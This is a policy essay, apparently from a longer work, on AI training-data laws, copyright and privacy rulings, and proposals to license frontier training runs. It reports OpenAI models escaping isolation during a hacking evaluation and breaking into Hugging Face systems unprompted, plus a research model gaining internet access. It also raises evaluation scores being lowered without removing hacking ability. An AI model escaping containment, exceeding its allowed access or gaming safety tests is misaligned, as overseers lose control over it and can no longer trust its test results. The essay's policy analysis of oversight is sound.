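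MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports that California calls the summaries ordinary facts about a product. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, also supports the law in its brief, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). Sokhansanj's *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (2026) argues that OpenAI and Anthropic weakened xAI's trade-secret claim by posting disclosures without apparent difficulty.

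But they had little difficulty because they disclosed few details. California's lawyers defend the law by stressing that it requires only high-level descriptions. If the state later demanded the names of individual data sets, xAI's objection would become much stronger. One of the appeal judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. A confidential report to a regulator would avoid much of this problem. Sokhansanj notes that SB 53, California's safety law, already lets companies remove trade secrets from what they publish.

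Members of Congress have proposed going further. The TRAIN Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would let copyright owners subpoena a developer's records if they believe in good faith that the developer used their work. If the developer didn't comply, a court would presume that it had copied the work. This would give developers a reason to keep good records, which a requirement to publish a summary does not. Another 2025 bill, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would let people sue companies that trained on their personal data or copyrighted work without their express consent.

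### China's limits on content

China goes beyond disclosure. Seven government agencies issued its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023. Article 7, which explicitly covers pretraining, requires developers to use data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, have consent or another legal basis for using personal information, and take effective measures to make the data more accurate, objective and diverse. An earlier draft would have made them guarantee those qualities. The final version also exempts models that a company doesn't offer to the public.

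"Objective" is no clearer an instruction than "fair", but China's cybersecurity standards committee turned the rules into numbers in February 2024. Under its *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a developer should:

1. Sample each source before collecting from it, and reject the source if more than 5 per cent of the material is "illegal or unhealthy".
2. Check the material again after collection, with the same limit.
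3. Filter what remains, using keywords, classifiers and human checks.
4. Have people read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the whole training set, of which at least 96 per cent must pass.
5. Run keywords and classifiers over at least 10 per cent of the training set, of which at least 98 per cent must pass.

A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025, as did another on the security of pretraining and fine-tuning data. Both are formally recommendations, but companies have a strong reason to follow them, because offering a chatbot to the Chinese public generally requires registering it with the authorities and submitting a security assessment. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had registered.

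This is the clearest answer to Ohm's worry that law can't give engineers usable instructions about pretraining, because an engineer can carry out all five steps. Sampling also makes the steps practical, since a small team can get through 4,000 items in a few weeks, however large the corpus is.

The same design makes the rules poor at finding rare material. Tarn's virology archive is 0.02 per cent of its data. If its documents are of ordinary length, a random sample of 4,000 would contain 0.8 of them on average, and would have a 45 per cent chance of containing none. Finding one wouldn't matter much, since the rules allow up to 160 items in the sample to fail. These limits suit material that is common on the web, such as pornography or banned political opinions. The committee tells developers to pay attention to long-term dangers, including the use of AI to make malware or biological and chemical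 weapons, but it sets no data test for them.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether developers follow the rules, because the authorities publish the names of registered services but not the assessments of their data. Chinese models avoid many political subjects, but developers can achieve this in post-training or with filters. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity post-trained DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight Chinese model, on about 40,000 prompts covering some 300 subjects that the Chinese government censors. The new version discussed subjects such as the Tiananmen Square killings. Either R1 had already learned about them in pretraining, in which case the data rules hadn't kept the facts out of the model, or the rules had kept them out and Perplexity put them back with a small amount of training.

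### Copying that later training can't undo

Ohm's advice to rely on post-training does not cover claims that the training itself was unlawful. Even if post-training stops a model from repeating any sentence of a stolen book, the model has still been trained on it. American courts have begun to decide which copying is unlawful, and so far much has depended on how the developer obtained the text.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over Anthropic's use of their books. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training a model on the books was fair use, which US law allows without the owner's permission. He ruled that it was also fair use for Anthropic to cut up and scan print books it had bought. But he ruled that downloading more than seven million pirated copies to build a permanent library was not fair use, even though Anthropic later bought some of the same titles. Anthropic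 settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which 13 authors sued over the Llama models. Meta won, mainly because the authors hadn't produced evidence that its models harmed the market for their books. Chhabria thought training without permission would be unlawful in many cases, because a model can flood the market with competing text. According to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*, the authors have asked for permission to appeal and point out that judges already disagree on the question. In February 2025, for example, a Delaware judge rejected fair use for a legal search tool trained on a competitor's case summaries, though that tool didn't generate text.

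Other claims depend on how a developer prepared its data. An artist sued Meta, alleging that it removed copyright information from images before training on them. A judge dismissed the suit in August 2026 but let the artist try again, according to Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*.

On Alsup's reasoning, a developer can avoid much of the legal risk by buying its books, which companies can afford to do. Tarn would spend $15 million to buy and scan 500,000 books at $30 each. At the rate in Anthropic's settlement, pirating them would cost $1.5 billion, 30 times the price of Tarn's training run.

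### Is the model itself a copy?

If a trained model contains copies of the works it was trained on, the developer may infringe copyright every time it duplicates or distributes the model. Two European courts disagreed on whether models contain such copies, in rulings issued within a week of each other in November 2025.

Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main claim about training because it couldn't show that the training had happened in Britain. It then argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The High Court rejected this argument because the model's parameters didn't store any of Getty's pictures. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim, because early versions of the model had sometimes reproduced its watermark.

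The German music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT recited in response to simple requests. The court held that the lyrics were fixed in the model's parameters and that this was itself a reproduction. It also held that the European exception for analysing text by computer didn't cover memorising whole works.

The facts explain part of the difference, since the model in the Munich case reproduced the song lyrics. Under that court's reasoning, a filter that stops a chatbot from reproducing lyrics doesn't solve the whole problem, because the copy remains in the model's parameters. Developers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicate text before training. Many already do this for other reasons, but a court that follows the Munich ruling would give them a legal reason to do it thoroughly.

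The London case also shows how a developer might escape a country's rules by training elsewhere. The AI Act's preamble addresses this by saying that anyone who sells a model in the EU should have a policy that respects European copyright reservations, wherever they trained it.

### Personal data

Almost any large collection of web text contains facts about people. Anthropic's *Model training notice* says that the company will incidentally collect personal data, such as names, contact information and details of people's work, though it isn't looking for data about particular individuals. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis for processing such data, and a company can't realistically ask everyone on the web for consent.

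Opinion 28/2024 of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, accepts that a developer may be able to rely on its "legitimate interests" to justify using personal data. The developer must have a lawful and specific interest, must need the data to pursue it, and must show that people's rights don't outweigh it, which depends partly on what those people could reasonably expect. In May 2025 a German appeal court in Cologne applied a similar test and refused to stop Meta from training on the public posts of adult users.

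The Board also considered models trained on personal data without a legal basis. If such a model still contains personal data, the original breach may make later uses unlawful too, and another company that deploys the model should check how the developer trained it. But if the model is anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to its operation, so the breach doesn't affect later use. To count as anonymous, a model must make it very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data from it, either from the parameters or by asking it questions. Work done after pretraining could help a developer meet this test, but it wouldn't make the original training lawful, and a regulator could still fine the developer for that.

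### From damages to deletion

| Remedy | Example | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement | None |
| Destroying the copied files | The same settlement | None |
| Banning particular output | The Munich ruling on song lyrics | The developer must stop it reciting them |
| Deleting the model | The order against Everalbum in 2021 | The developer loses it |

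Everalbum ran a photo storage app and used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The US Federal Trade Commission made the company delete the pictures of people who had closed their accounts, along with the models it had trained on users' photos. In 2022 the commission imposed a similar order on WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, which had collected children's data through a diet app. EU privacy regulators can also order a developer to erase unlawfully processed data or, if that isn't possible, the whole data set or the model, according to the European Data Protection Board's opinion.

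Deleting a model was a modest loss for a company like Everalbum, but Tarn would lose a $50 million training run and all the model's income while it trained another. Judges and regulators have to keep remedies proportionate, so they are unlikely to order a model deleted over one disputed source out of thousands. The New York Times asked for the destruction of OpenAI's models in its 2023 copyright suit, but a court that considers training fair use would have no grounds to order it.

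Deletion also works poorly once copies have spread, because a court can't recall an open-weight model from the people who have downloaded it. And if Tarn has used the model it must delete to write training data for a successor, the order would have to specify whether the successor must be deleted too.

Tarn can limit its exposure by training on the disputed sources only in the last tenth of the run. It could then delete the final model, return to a checkpoint saved before that point and repeat the rest for about $5 million. Tarn would have to prove that the checkpoint was not trained on those sources, which is an argument for the records discussed earlier.

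### Rules with someone to enforce them

These laws mostly restrict data that has little to do with safety. Copyright law protects a poem and privacy law protects a scientist's address, but neither restricts training on the methods in a virology archive whose authors have released it for anyone to use. China's rules would cover the archive only if it counted as unlawful or unhealthy, and even then it would probably pass the sampling check.

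Copyright law can even make pretraining data harder to inspect. Anthropic's settlement requires it to destroy the pirated files, which a safety inspector would need to learn what a model was trained on. A developer could keep hashes of the files, since a hash doesn't contain the text, but a hash is useful only to an inspector who already has a copy of the document.

Even so, the lawsuits revealed more about pretraining data than the official summaries have. Willison (2025) noted that Alsup's judgment was full of behind-the-scenes details about how Anthropic trained its models. The plaintiffs' lawyers could demand internal documents and question employees under oath, and the prospect of damages gave them a financial reason to do so. Neither California's summaries nor the EU's are backed by similar powers or incentives yet.

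A safety rule wouldn't attract plaintiffs as copyright law does. An author can find out that a book is on a pirate site and expect to be paid for it. Keeping a virus protocol out of a model benefits the public as a whole, so no individual has a similar reason to sue, and by the time there were victims it would be too late for the rule to protect them. A regulator would have to investigate as the authors' lawyers did, with the power to demand documents and question staff. The Commission can now request documents from developers, but it has said it won't use the training summaries to check what went into a model.

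## Should a developer need permission to start or continue a large training run?

The laws in force in Europe and America let developers decide whether to train. Tarn, the invented company, may have to notify an official or describe its data, but it can start training without waiting for an answer. A prior approval rule would make it wait. The case for such a rule depends on harm that can happen before a model goes on sale, and real cases of this occurred in 2026.

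### Harm before release

Suppose a law let Tarn train any model but required a safety test before release. A thief could copy the model before then. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up 800 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Tarn's own staff might use the model for months to write code and run experiments, with access to systems that no customer would get. If Tarn published the parameters after a flawed test, nobody could recall the copies.

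In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) made an early case for prior approval based on similar concerns: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of deployed models, and models spread. They proposed safety standards, registration, and a regulator with enforcement powers. They also considered requiring licences to release the most advanced models, and perhaps to develop them, but thought only the riskiest activities would justify a licence.

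A model can also do damage while its developer is testing it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an internal evaluation of hacking ability for which the company had reduced its models' safeguards. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that House members responded in July 2026 with a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models.

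Two months later, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The incident happened during a training run, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), so no customer was involved.

These incidents refute Howard's claim that a model can't cause harm before it is used, unless testing counts as use. If it does, a law regulating use would have to cover what engineers do in the laboratory, which is much the same as regulating development.

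OpenAI's supporters can point out that the company stopped without an order, and probably sooner than a regulator could have made it stop. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds. But OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume, and outsiders rarely hear when a company notices a problem and carries on. The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

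### Do these dangers come from pretraining?

During ordinary pretraining, a model can't break into anything, because the training software only scores its predictions. In reinforcement learning, engineers may give the model a computer and a task. Software then carries out what the model writes, so the engineers need to isolate the machines running that software. Tests of hacking ability need the same isolation, which failed in the Hugging Face incident.

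OpenAI seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It doesn't propose the same requirement for pretraining. So the incidents are a good reason to control reinforcement learning and internal testing, but a weak reason to require a licence to begin pretraining.

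The risk of theft is a better reason, because a checkpoint is worth stealing long before the run ends. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic had put off a training run. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a technology newsletter, the company moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest, to protect its models' parameters better and improve alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had caused the delay. A company that doubts its security can best improve it before a run starts, when there are no new parameters to steal.

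A law that treated the stages of training differently would have to define where one ends and the next begins, but developers increasingly mix them. Lawmakers could instead base the stricter duties on what the model is connected to. Those duties could start when software first executes what the model writes, or when the model can first reach a network, whatever the developer calls that stage.

### What each proposal would let the government stop

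| Proposal | What it could stop | Who decides | On what evidence | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | Release, perhaps training | A regulator | Risk assessments and outside scrutiny | Fines or loss of the licence |
| S. 2938, Hawley and Blumenthal | Release | Energy Department | Whether the developer takes part in testing | At least $1 million a day |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Training and release | A new cabinet-level agency | Its own reviews of models | Up to 20 years in prison, or the end of the company |
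| Senate draft | Release | The government, subject to the courts | Still under negotiation in September | Block on release |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Release and use | A federal judge | An imminent, catastrophic threat | Court order |
| Amodei's November principles | Training and release | A qualified agency | Capabilities compared with safeguards | Block on training or release |

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (Hawley, 2025), Senate bill S. 2938, would forbid anyone to release an advanced system without taking part in an Energy Department testing programme. The bill is milder than its penalty suggests because it sets no pass mark. A developer whose model did badly would get a formal report on the risks and could still release it.

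The bill would affect pretraining through its demands for information. The department could ask anyone who takes steps to start a training run for the code, the parameters and the training data. That would give officials far more of Tarn's data than the European summary does. The bill leaves licensing for later. Within 360 days the department would have to recommend a permanent system, including licensing requirements, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

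Only the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would stop advanced training by default. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar say their bill would ban superintelligent systems outright and pause other advanced development until a new agency has rules and a review process in place. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the result as a permit system. The agency's head would decide what counts as "advanced", could change the threshold as technology improves, and would have complete access to a laboratory's computers and buildings. Tarn could not apply for a permit until the agency existed, which could take years.

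Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a narrower bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report on its terms. Developers of the most capable models would have a duty to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophe. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. By mid-September the negotiators had published no text and were still arguing over who would test the models.

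Anthropic's draft bill sets the highest bar for intervention. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), a model would have to pose an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. An independent evaluator who found such a threat would tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department, and no other agency, could ask a judge in Washington to suspend the model.

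The word "imminent" would make this power hard to use early. Suppose tests show that Tarn's half-trained model could help a novice attack a water utility. Tarn's lawyers could argue that the danger isn't imminent until an attacker has a copy of the model, and by then a judge can't do much about it.

Amodei's position has changed quickly. In June, he compared AI models to aircraft in *Policy on the AI Exponential* and proposed that every model above a compute threshold undergo outside tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could block the release of a model that failed. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation that go further.

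Under these principles, a developer would have to assess a model's risks when training or internal use begins, and the government could block an internal training run. One principle would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself. Parekh calls the power to block training "something close to a license to train", because an agency could use it without an imminent threat. That goes well beyond the bill Anthropic was circulating a month earlier. Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

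On the same day, OpenAI's leaders published an essay calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Parekh notes that the essay specifies no government role or means of enforcement, though OpenAI's policy paper on cyber defence supports government measures to change companies' incentives and help them coordinate.

A power to block also differs from a licence in what happens if officials do nothing. Tarn would have to wait under a licence, but could keep training under a power to block. A slow agency would therefore delay developers in the first case and expose the public to any harm from the run in the second.

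None of the proposals had become law by early December 2026. S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025, and the Sanders-Casar bill is pending in the House as H.R. 10538. Wilkins doesn't doubt that the Sanders-Casar bill could affect the industry but leaves open whether moderate Democrats will support it. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception for Amodei's ideas outside Anthropic. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses. Democrats will then control both houses, but President Trump could veto any bill they pass.

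### What the administration has done instead

The Trump administration has chosen cooperation over licences. Its main policy is Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order directs agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability.

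Section 3(c) of the order rules out using the scheme to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. This limits what officials can do under that part of the order, but Congress could still pass a licensing law. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to join, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if 30 days isn't long enough to find the risks.

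Ten days after signing the order, the administration restricted access to two models anyway. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing national security concerns that it didn't define. Anthropic halted access on 12 June. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access resumed the next day.

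So the United States can already use export controls to block a model in some circumstances. The episode supports the case for a new law more than the opposing case that existing powers are enough, because a company facing such an order can't tell what it has to fix. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. A law with stated grounds, deadlines and a right of appeal would protect Tarn better than the present arrangement does, even if it gave officials more formal power.

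On 29 September, during OpenAI's pause, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Basu, the one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. It mentions future laws or regulations only vaguely. President Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei described it as a start, and the Trump adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The accord may make it more embarrassing for a signatory to skip an audit, but it gives no official the power to stop a training run.

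In Congress, the main alternative to approval is a pair of House proposals based on audits. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) would license auditors and let developers train without prior approval. It would cover developers with more than $50 million in annual revenue once they start training a model with more than 10^26 operations, including post-training. Licensed auditors would then check whether a developer's precautions were adequate, which the draft defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks.

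The draft would also stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. If Congress passed this ban without creating a federal power to approve training runs, no American government could require permission to train during those years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the plan does too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In his November essay, Amodei instead calls for a federal minimum that states may exceed in most areas, although his company's draft bill would override some state laws.

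In July the sponsors took the provisions on advanced AI out of the draft and introduced them separately as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes its main tools as audits and transparency reports. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) adds that the duties grow with the developer's size. The News International reports that the act would also let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, so it too would intervene at release.

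### Judging a model that doesn't exist yet

When Tarn applies for permission, officials can see only a plan, which doesn't show what dangerous things the model will be able to do. Amodei concedes much of this in his June essay, writing that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions and that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. For those reasons, he had supported only transparency laws in earlier years.

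If the law required officials to predict whether a finished model would be dangerous, they would be guessing. They might refuse nearly every developer out of caution, or approve every developer under pressure from industry.

But officials can judge Tarn's preparations. Before the run, they can try to break into the cluster, check that the data filter works, and read the plan for testing checkpoints. They can also test Tarn's previous model, which is usually the best available guide to the next one. American drug regulation works similarly. A company that wants to try a new drug on people submits its laboratory and animal results and a plan for the trial, and may begin after 30 days unless the Food and Drug Administration objects. The agency doesn't need to know beforehand that the drug is safe and effective, because the trial is meant to find that out.

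AI developers have no tests as well established as the standard animal tests that drug companies use. OpenAI calls a full safety case, meaning a complete, evidence-based argument about risk, an "aspirational north star". It admits that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Officials could therefore have good grounds to refuse permission over poor security, but much weaker grounds over a predicted capability.

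### Who gains from a licence?

In June, Amodei proposed that the government block dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The suspicion is reasonable, because a licence can protect established companies.

Suppose an application costs $5 million to prepare and the agency takes 60 days to decide. The $5 million adds 10 per cent to the cost of Tarn's $50 million run, but only 0.5 per cent to that of a $1 billion run. The delay could cost Tarn more than the application. If it has already rented its 16,000 processors, leaving them idle for 60 days costs $46 million, which almost doubles the cost of the run. A large company could use its processors to serve customers while it waited. It would also have previous models to show the agency, and staff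 who already knew the officials.

Much of this depends on how Congress writes the law. If Tarn could apply while it was still collecting data, the 60 days would do it little harm. Automatic approval after a deadline would stop the agency from holding up a newcomer indefinitely. Congress could also exempt smaller runs. A licence requirement that started at 10^26 FLOP, where a run costs about $140 million, would mostly affect companies for which $5 million is a minor expense.

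Rules that apply only at the frontier can help companies that are behind. Amodei's principles would cover only developers at or near the frontier, and he notes that the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay is therefore a serious setback for a leader and an opportunity for its rivals. A challenger would lose that advantage once it caught up and had to apply for permission itself.

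The greater risk to competition is official discretion. An agency that can refuse a licence on vague grounds can favour one company over another, and the companies with the most money will try hardest to influence it. Amodei asks for safeguards against political favouritism for this reason. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce this risk but not remove it, because officials would still have to judge whether a company's precautions were good enough.

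### Developers in other countries

An American licence wouldn't bind Moonshot or any other company that trains its models in China. Amodei estimates that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If an agency delayed every American developer by 90 days, it would use up a quarter to half of that lead. A further delay for each new model could eventually use up all of it.

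This is a powerful objection to the Sanders-Casar pause, which could last much longer than 90 days. Their bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, but the pause wouldn't wait for other countries to agree. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of training and certain dangerous research in both countries at once. Verification would be central because the two governments don't trust each other. Nothing close to this exists yet. Amodei's November essay credits the White House with steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which is useful but far from an agreement on training.

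The objection is much weaker against a short security review. A Chinese competitor that stole Tarn's model would get the result of a $50 million run without training anything. If officials found and fixed the security flaw in 30 days, the delay might protect more of America's lead than it lost.

### Too few officials, and unclear definitions

A licensing agency would need enough experts to decide quickly. The EU's AI Office had 36 people in its evaluation unit when it began enforcement. The Congressional Research Service notes that Executive Order 14409 relies on existing budgets, and that it's unclear what resources agencies will have for tasks such as developing the tests.

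A regulator may be able to staff the reviews if the licence covers few runs. METR's investigation at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half people for eleven weeks, or roughly half a person-year. A review twice that size for each of 30 runs a year would occupy about 32 people. Recruiting that many people who understand frontier training and will work for a government salary is harder than funding their positions.

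Both Anthropic's draft and the Great American draft would therefore rely on private evaluators. Under Anthropic's draft, a developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. But an evaluator that wants to be hired again would still have a reason to please the developer. The government could weaken that incentive by assigning evaluators itself and charging developers a fixed fee.

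Definitions are a harder problem for the strictest proposals. The Sanders-Casar summary defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Models already on sale outperform most people at many kinds of cognitive work, so a prosecutor could argue that the ban covers them. The definition also includes systems that somebody could easily modify to reach that level. Tarn can't predict exactly what its model will be able to do, so it couldn't know when it started a run whether it was committing a crime punishable by 20 years in prison.

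A compute threshold avoids that uncertainty but is a poor measure of danger. Capability thresholds, which Amodei now prefers to limits on compute, track danger more closely. They also give a company a reason to improve its safeguards, since a capable model can go ahead if its protections are strong enough. But nobody can measure a model's capabilities until there is something to test. A law could use compute to determine which runs an agency reviews, and tests of the model during training to determine whether those runs continue.

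### Checks at several points in a run

This would make approval a series of smaller decisions, each based on evidence that exists at the time. Companies already do something similar. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release. Developers who have signed the EU's code of practice test their models at chosen points and judge for themselves whether to go on. A staged licence would let a regulator set some of the criteria. For Tarn it might work like this:

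| When | What officials can examine | What they could require |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days before pretraining | Security, data filter, test plan, previous model | Better security before the run starts |
| Every 3 trillion tokens | Tests of the latest checkpoint | Tighter security, or a halt |
| Before the model can run programs or use a network | The base model and the isolation of its machines | Repairs before reinforcement learning begins |
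| Before most staff can use it | Tests of how it behaves when it works by itself | Limits on what it can access |
| Before release | The finished model and its safeguards | Changes, delay or refusal |

Tarn could keep training while officials studied the results of each check. Stopping for three days at each of four checkpoints would cost $9.2 million, or 18 per cent of the run's cost. If Tarn didn't stop, it would learn of a bad result about three days late, after training the model on roughly 700 billion more tokens. For most dangers that delay is a small risk, provided that the machines are secure and the model can't yet act.

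Tarn and the regulator should agree in advance how to respond to different test results. They might decide that if a checkpoint solves more than 20 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, Tarn must move it to more secure machines before continuing, and that above 50 per cent it must stop training. This would prevent the regulator from inventing a stricter standard for a company it dislikes, or Tarn from dismissing a test because it didn't like the score. Choosing the thresholds would still require judgement, and developers might train their models in ways that lower the scores without removing the ability to hack.

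The early checks will miss some dangers. A base model may fail a test only because it doesn't follow instructions well, so evaluators would need to give each checkpoint some post-training before testing it. Even then, later training can add abilities the checkpoint lacked, as Moonshot found with hacking. Reinforcement learning therefore needs its own checks, perhaps each time the developer has used a set amount of compute or the model's test scores have risen by a set amount.

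No government has tried a staged licence for AI, so its benefits are unproven. The check before a model can act has the strongest support, because the incidents at OpenAI involved models that could already do things on a computer. It would also come early enough for the developer to keep the base model on isolated machines. The check before pretraining has a narrower justification, and an agency wouldn't know enough at that stage to use it to predict a model's abilities.

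The last check matters most for an open-weight developer, because release is irreversible. Officials should test the model as an attacker would use it, after removing the outer filters and fine-tuning away the refusals.
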